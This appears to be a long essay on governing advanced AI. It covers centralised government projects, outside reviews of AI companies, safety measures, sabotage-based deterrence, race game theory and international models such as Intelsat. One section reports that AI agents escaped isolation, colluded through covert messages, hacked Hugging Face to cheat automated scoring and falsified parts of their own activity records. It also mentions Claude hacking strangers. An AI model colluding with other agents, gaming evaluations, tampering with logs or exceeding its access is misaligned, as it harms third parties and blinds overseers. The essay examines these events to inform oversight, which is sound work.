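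Some of those who stayed objected. In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before using it on a city. In July, 70 scientists signed a petition by Szilard asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on published terms. Groves delayed the petition, and Truman never saw it. The Interim Committee, a civilian body advising the President on atomic energy, consulted four physicists, who could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that the physicists weren't full members and that nobody had to follow their advice.

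Continuing may still have been right, but nobody in the project had the job of asking whether the original reason for it still applied. An AI programme could reach the same point if its managers learned that China was much further behind than they had thought, or that their own models were too dangerous to develop further. Barnett and Scher want such a project to choose in advance the warning signs that would make it change course. They also point out that changing course might require its leaders to give up power. A better safeguard would be to end the programme on a fixed date unless Congress voted to renew it, after hearing from intelligence officials outside the programme.

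### Two outside reviews in 2026

Outsiders have learned a good deal about private AI developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, study what the agents had done. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

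The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software, some of which were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on those exercises found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, which matters to any developer that relies on such records to monitor its agents. They had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records that the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale.

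The terms favoured OpenAI. It set the dates and questions, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. The first visit was planned for two days, but after the investigators complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them much more data and invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The investigators said that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of their decisions about wording, but they stood by their conclusions. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry, including into whether particular training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

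The October review was smaller. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of that report. They agreed the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

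A classified project could arrange something like the October review. One existing model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts inspect nuclear weapons plants. The board has a legal right of entry, which METR lacks, and the Energy Department must answer its recommendations but doesn't have to accept them. But a project could classify such a board's criticisms, and the public might see only the reassuring version.

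The July investigation would be harder to repeat in a secret programme, which would almost certainly classify the hacking methods that filled the agents' messages. But a sealed project might have prevented the attack, because agents without internet access couldn't have reached Hugging Face.

A single project would also end comparisons between developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the danger from AI agents working inside those companies. When several competitors agree to an inspection, a company that refuses looks as if it has something to hide, and a monopoly wouldn't face that pressure.

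### Private companies conceal things too

Supporters of a state programme can reply that companies already keep secrets and choose what their inspectors may publish. They can point to METR's reviews of Anthropic. In May 2026, METR said that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates research. METR then studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

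Some critics think METR is too weak to matter. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to AI companies. Its strongest point is that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR. Companies have also given officials misleading accounts. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude hacked strangers were best understood as the result of a configuration mistake, then backed away from the letter. Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled it better, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

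The most direct evidence is the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired them for a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests first. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. The Associated Press reported that the three also feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

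Outsiders can't tell which account is true without knowing what the researchers shared. Either way, a company can dismiss the people its outside investigators depend on, and other employees will notice.

But the public heard both sides within days. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time and published an essay saying that the companies weren't being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes it at length. When Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, he agreed not to tell his colleagues why, and let them think he was worried about his wife in Poland. Someone who left a classified AI programme and published an essay about its dangers could go to prison.

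The state has some checks that companies lack. Congressional committees can hold secret hearings, and inspectors general can demand documents. These checks would be most useful if Congress set them up before the programme started. But they don't help the public much if a committee learns of a danger and can't tell anyone.

### Proposed safeguards

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development, but considers how to make a centralised project less dangerous. Its organisational measures draw on nuclear regulation, aviation and factories.

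| Measure | How it would work | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Technical teams report at fixed intervals, after each large increase in computing, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability | Misalignment that leaders learn about too late |
| Dissent channel | A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, rules on a safety complaint, and a representative can keep the employee anonymous | Secrecy, and mistaken technical bets |
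| Emergency pause | Any technical employee can stop a training run, and longer pauses need more senior approval | Misalignment, and pressure to rush |
| Checkpoints | Teams must present evidence of safety before training, after it, before internal use, and before giving a model more access | Misalignment, and pressure to rush |
| Expert board | Civilian specialists, with legal power from Congress, must approve each checkpoint by a large majority | Unsafe decisions by the project's managers |
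| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors look for faults in the safety work, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe | Safety methods that only seem to work |

The emergency pause resembles a practice at Toyota, where any production line worker can pull a cord to stop the line. An employee who stopped a training run might have to justify the decision within an hour, and the board would settle a serious dispute within several more hours. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this power but thinks the risk is worth taking, because there might be very little time to act on a dangerous model.

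Urgent warnings could travel through something like CRITIC, the system American intelligence agencies use to alert the President. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

These measures would help most with misalignment and somewhat with secrecy and bad technical bets. They wouldn't protect the programme from cancellation, and the checkpoints would slow it down further. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses. A programme that followed her rules might have to pause when its sponsors most wanted speed.

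She leaves the concentration of power outside the scope of her proposals, though she says it deserves serious thought. It also threatens those proposals. Her models for the board include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members serve fixed terms so that they can act independently. In June 2025 President Trump fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, years before his term ended. She also suggests a special inspector general for the audits. In January 2025 Trump had fired about 17 inspectors general, and a judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

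Congress could make a board harder to capture by requiring the programme to stop training new models whenever the board lacked enough members to vote. A president who fired the board's experts would then halt the work instead of freeing it from supervision. This would protect the board only as long as the people running the programme obeyed the law.

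## How rivals might respond, and the option of a joint programme

German intelligence learned very little about the Manhattan Project, and German bombers couldn't have reached its plants in Tennessee. China would know about an American AI programme from the start, because Congress would have to fund it and its data centres would be visible in satellite photographs. China could respond by racing, stealing the results, attacking the project or asking to share in it.

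### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that rivals would attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the training-data company Scale AI, is now Meta's chief AI officer. Their argument has five steps:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including ones that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. Nobody could rely on its promise not to use them.
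2. The likeliest way to get there is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. One country might pull far ahead, or lose control of what it had built. Other countries would be in danger either way.
3. Rivals could see such a project and damage it, because it would need huge data centres and scarce chips.
4. A government that feared for its survival would rather damage the project than wait for it to succeed.
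5. Since every major power knows this, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance.

They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state would sabotage a project before it was finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares such sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

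Attackers would climb an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly serious steps that gives the other side chances to back down. They might spy on a project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then openly hack its data centres, then bomb them. The last step would be to threaten things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because it would be a conspicuous target and because its supporters assume that China would accept permanent inferiority without acting to prevent it. Aschenbrenner thought better security was reason enough for a government project, but moving the chips to a fortified site could look like preparation for ignoring other countries' threats. Hendrycks and his co-authors would prefer governments to build data centres far from cities, where a strike would kill fewer people, and to let one another inspect them. They leave open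 the possibility of the major powers later developing superintelligence together under close supervision.

### Would the threat work?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies could tell how close a rival was to superintelligence. Satellites can find data centres but not new algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model built for much less than its American competitors were spending. Spies could also raise false alarms. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might think China was close to superintelligence and attack it.

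Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without their proposal. They also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would give rivals time to act. The first reply is only partly right, because a government that had prepared an attack and announced what would trigger it could go from a misreading to war more quickly.

The trigger for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks's main example is the start of a recursion, but companies are automating their research gradually, so no particular day would clearly justify an attack. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis also found the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

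Sabotage might not stop a project either. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to an earlier copy if somebody corrupts the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects but never halted one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that sabotage would slow projects without halting them, and warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to hackers, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

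Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even if they don't stop a determined rival, because they would force it to spend money on protection and might push it towards less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable argument that threats could delay a rival, but it is weaker than the original claim that no country could expect to finish.

Another problem is that a government may have little to lose by ignoring the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) point out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country loses its programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope. To change this, an attacker would have to threaten something beyond the programme, such as ports or power grids, which is much closer to starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats often work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear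 response to a devastating cyberattack, and nobody has tested exactly what would trigger one.

History offers only limited support for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states will deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants in 2025. But the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Bombing the data centres of a country that already has nuclear weapons would be much riskier. Hacking and spying are more plausible, since states already do both in peacetime. The most likely result of MAIM is therefore years of sabotage that slows both sides, with a constant risk that one of them goes too far.

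Some RAND researchers would rely less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States more resilient, so that a rival would gain less by being first. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr adds mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience makes sense if advanced AI gives its first owner a limited advantage, but it would help much less against the overwhelming advantage that Hendrycks fears.

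### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the race to build superintelligence make racing a mistake. They assumed that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

On those assumptions, a rival has reason to attack before the leader finishes. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the leader to avoid this, none of them promising. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might keep its project secret, but the data centres are too big to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)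 argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

The same assumptions make loss of control a bigger danger. A system that could overpower every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. If its abilities jumped suddenly enough to beat every rival, researchers would have little time to learn how to control it. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled such a system could overpower their own country's institutions.

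They conclude that both countries should prefer that nobody build superintelligence. This makes the race a "trust dilemma", in which each side wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their numbers below, higher is better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | You get 10, rival gets 10 | You get 0, rival gets 2 |
| **You race** | You get 2, rival gets 0 | You get 1, rival gets 1 |

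(In the usual order, row player first, the paper's own table gives the 2 to the side that holds back alone. That would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts the text. The table here follows the text.)

Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent, so inspectors could miss a lot and still give both sides enough confidence to hold back.

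But this depends heavily on valuing winning alone at only 2. A government that valued it at 12 would race whatever it expected its rival to do. If its rival felt the same, both would race and end up with 1 instead of 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman avoid this by assuming that governments want only to survive, which is the reason supporters usually give for racing. Some supporters want more than survival. In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

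Even a government that only wants to survive might race. In one of the paper's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control itself. It therefore goes ahead. But if building also brought a 15 percent chance of an equally disastrous war, the total risk would be 23.5 percent (1 − 0.90 × 0.85), and stopping would be safer. Even without the risk of war, stopping would be safer if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

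The assumptions imply that a race would be much more dangerous than its supporters tend to admit, but they don't quite establish that it is self-defeating. That depends on how likely war and loss of control are, and on how well inspections work. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI. By late 2026 that expectation looked doubtful, because the companies closest to superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and their research depends on much the same models and chips. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would be harder if training needed much less computing power or if developers could spread it over many sites.

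### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments were talking by late 2026, though not about stopping AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and President Trump agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. They also created a "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue"; "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general.

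Trump had asked American companies a few weeks earlier not to slow down. Before the summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi put more emphasis on keeping AI under human control. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, compared the channel to the Cold War link between the White House and the Kremlin, and noted that most governments have no AI department to call. Greer also said that advanced chips, "the crown jewels of American technology", weren't part of the talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House hadn't explained what would count as an incident or what each side would have to share.

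In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI shouldn't take major military action by itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that neither government had put this in a written statement. Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The United States will keep restricting advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), though it licenses some sales.

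The channel could still be valuable. In July OpenAI's agents attacked an American company without anyone ordering them to. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether Washington was responsible, and a phone call might have helped. But a caller can lie, and none of the reported terms included inspections or limits on training, so neither government could use them to check whether the other was holding back.

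### How Intelsat worked

Countries have shared a strategic technology before, at least among allies. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites, and the telephone company AT&T planned to build an international system. American officials worried that AT&T would neglect poor countries, where Washington was competing with the Soviet Union for influence. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes the government's alternative, Intelsat. They recommend Intelsat as a model, so their account may be favourable.

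In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company in which telephone carriers and the general public each owned half the shares. The President appointed three of its 15 directors. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own a global satellite system. Members invested money and paid for what they used, and in return received satellite service, a share of the profits, and free access to the inventions and technical data. COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Companies from a member country could expect work in proportion to the member's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

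Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which gave the United States about 60 percent at first. Major decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If a dispute over certain matters, such as the budget or a launch, lasted 60 days, the extra share needed fell to 8.5 percent, and the Europeans could no longer block the decision. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

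The allies accepted American control partly because the first agreement was temporary. They expected the American lead to shrink, and they got better terms in an agreement that took effect in 1973.

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | About 60 percent, never below 50.5 | No more than 40 percent |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
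| Regional satellite systems | Forbidden | Possible, through a set procedure |
| Main governing body | A committee with weighted votes | An assembly with one vote per country, plus two bodies in which investment or use counted |

The United States therefore gave up its majority, its control of the management and some of its technical secrets. But it kept its military satellites separate, and it had controlled the system when members made the most important technical choices. One was to use satellites that stay above the same point on the Earth, which suited poorer countries because the ground stations were cheaper.

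Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat later lost business to national and regional satellites and then to fibre-optic cables. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to support it, and its members privatised it in 2001.

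### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar think a similar consortium could build advanced AI, though they don't claim that an international project is the best approach. The United States would keep the largest vote, and its allies would get a say and a share of the benefits. The allies would have more to bargain with than they did in 1964, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips and a Dutch one, ASML, makes machines that are essential to chip factories.

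Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* gives a more detailed design. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Nobody outside the project could train frontier models. The aims are to give the project a monopoly on developing advanced AI and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

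The temporary agreement would be the hardest part of Intelsat to copy. European governments could wait for better terms because nothing COMSAT did in the 1960s could make the American lead permanent. If the first few years of advanced AI might decide who dominates afterwards, a promise to renegotiate later is worth much less. One question MacAskill and Hadshar leave open is how to enforce members' promises against a country with a decisive advantage.

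The American government also had more to contribute in 1964 than it would have now. It had paid for much of the early satellite research and owned every American launcher, whereas private companies own the best AI models.

Above all, Intelsat didn't include America's rival, the Soviet Union. The United States negotiated outside the United Nations partly because it feared that the Soviets would delay the talks. The Soviet Union could tolerate being left out of a telephone network, but China might see an AI project run by the United States and its allies as the same bid for dominance that Hendrycks describes, with more countries behind it. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that including China could reduce the risk of war, but they expect a small group of allies to reach agreement much more easily.

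### CERN and the Baruch Plan

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has been running since 1954. Its member states pay roughly according to national income and have one vote each on its council. Its founding agreement rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. This arrangement would suit research on how to test AI models and keep them under control, since a country loses little by sharing that research, but it wouldn't suit building advanced AI, because publishing the best model would give it away.

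The Baruch Plan did include the rival, the Soviet Union. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. Under the plan, the authority could inspect any country, and no government could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

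The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, because it would otherwise have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. When the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December, the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it then failed in the Security Council. Stalin might have refused any version, but the order of the steps gave him a good excuse. An American offer to share AI after China had stopped its own work would have the same fault.

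### What a rival would have to gain

China would join only if it expected to do better inside the programme than in a race. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 and the winner of a race takes all of it. If each government thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each will want at least 60 to join. Those demands add up to more than 100, so the two governments can't reach a deal.

Now suppose both also believe that a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster that leaves them with nothing. Racing is then worth only 0.8 × 60, or 48, to each. Together they want 96, so a safe joint programme worth 100 could satisfy both. If the joint programme had a 5 percent risk of disaster, it would be worth 95 and the deal would fail again. Governments that agree racing is dangerous therefore have more room to bargain. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in Shenzhen and doesn't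 seem to rate the danger very highly.

China would also want protection against being cheated. In a consortium where Americans had 52 percent of the votes, it would need a veto over the most dangerous steps. It would probably want some of the chips and copies of the models on its own territory, so that it didn't lose everything if the others expelled it. And it would want to inspect American data centres at the same time as Americans inspected Chinese ones. The demand for chips alone might be too much for Washington, which in September refused to discuss selling its best ones.

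An agreement not to build superintelligence would require less of both sides than a joint programme, because neither would have to hand over chips or models. It would still need inspectors to look for secret projects. A joint programme would need them just as much, since a member could take part in the shared work while running a better-funded project of its own at home.
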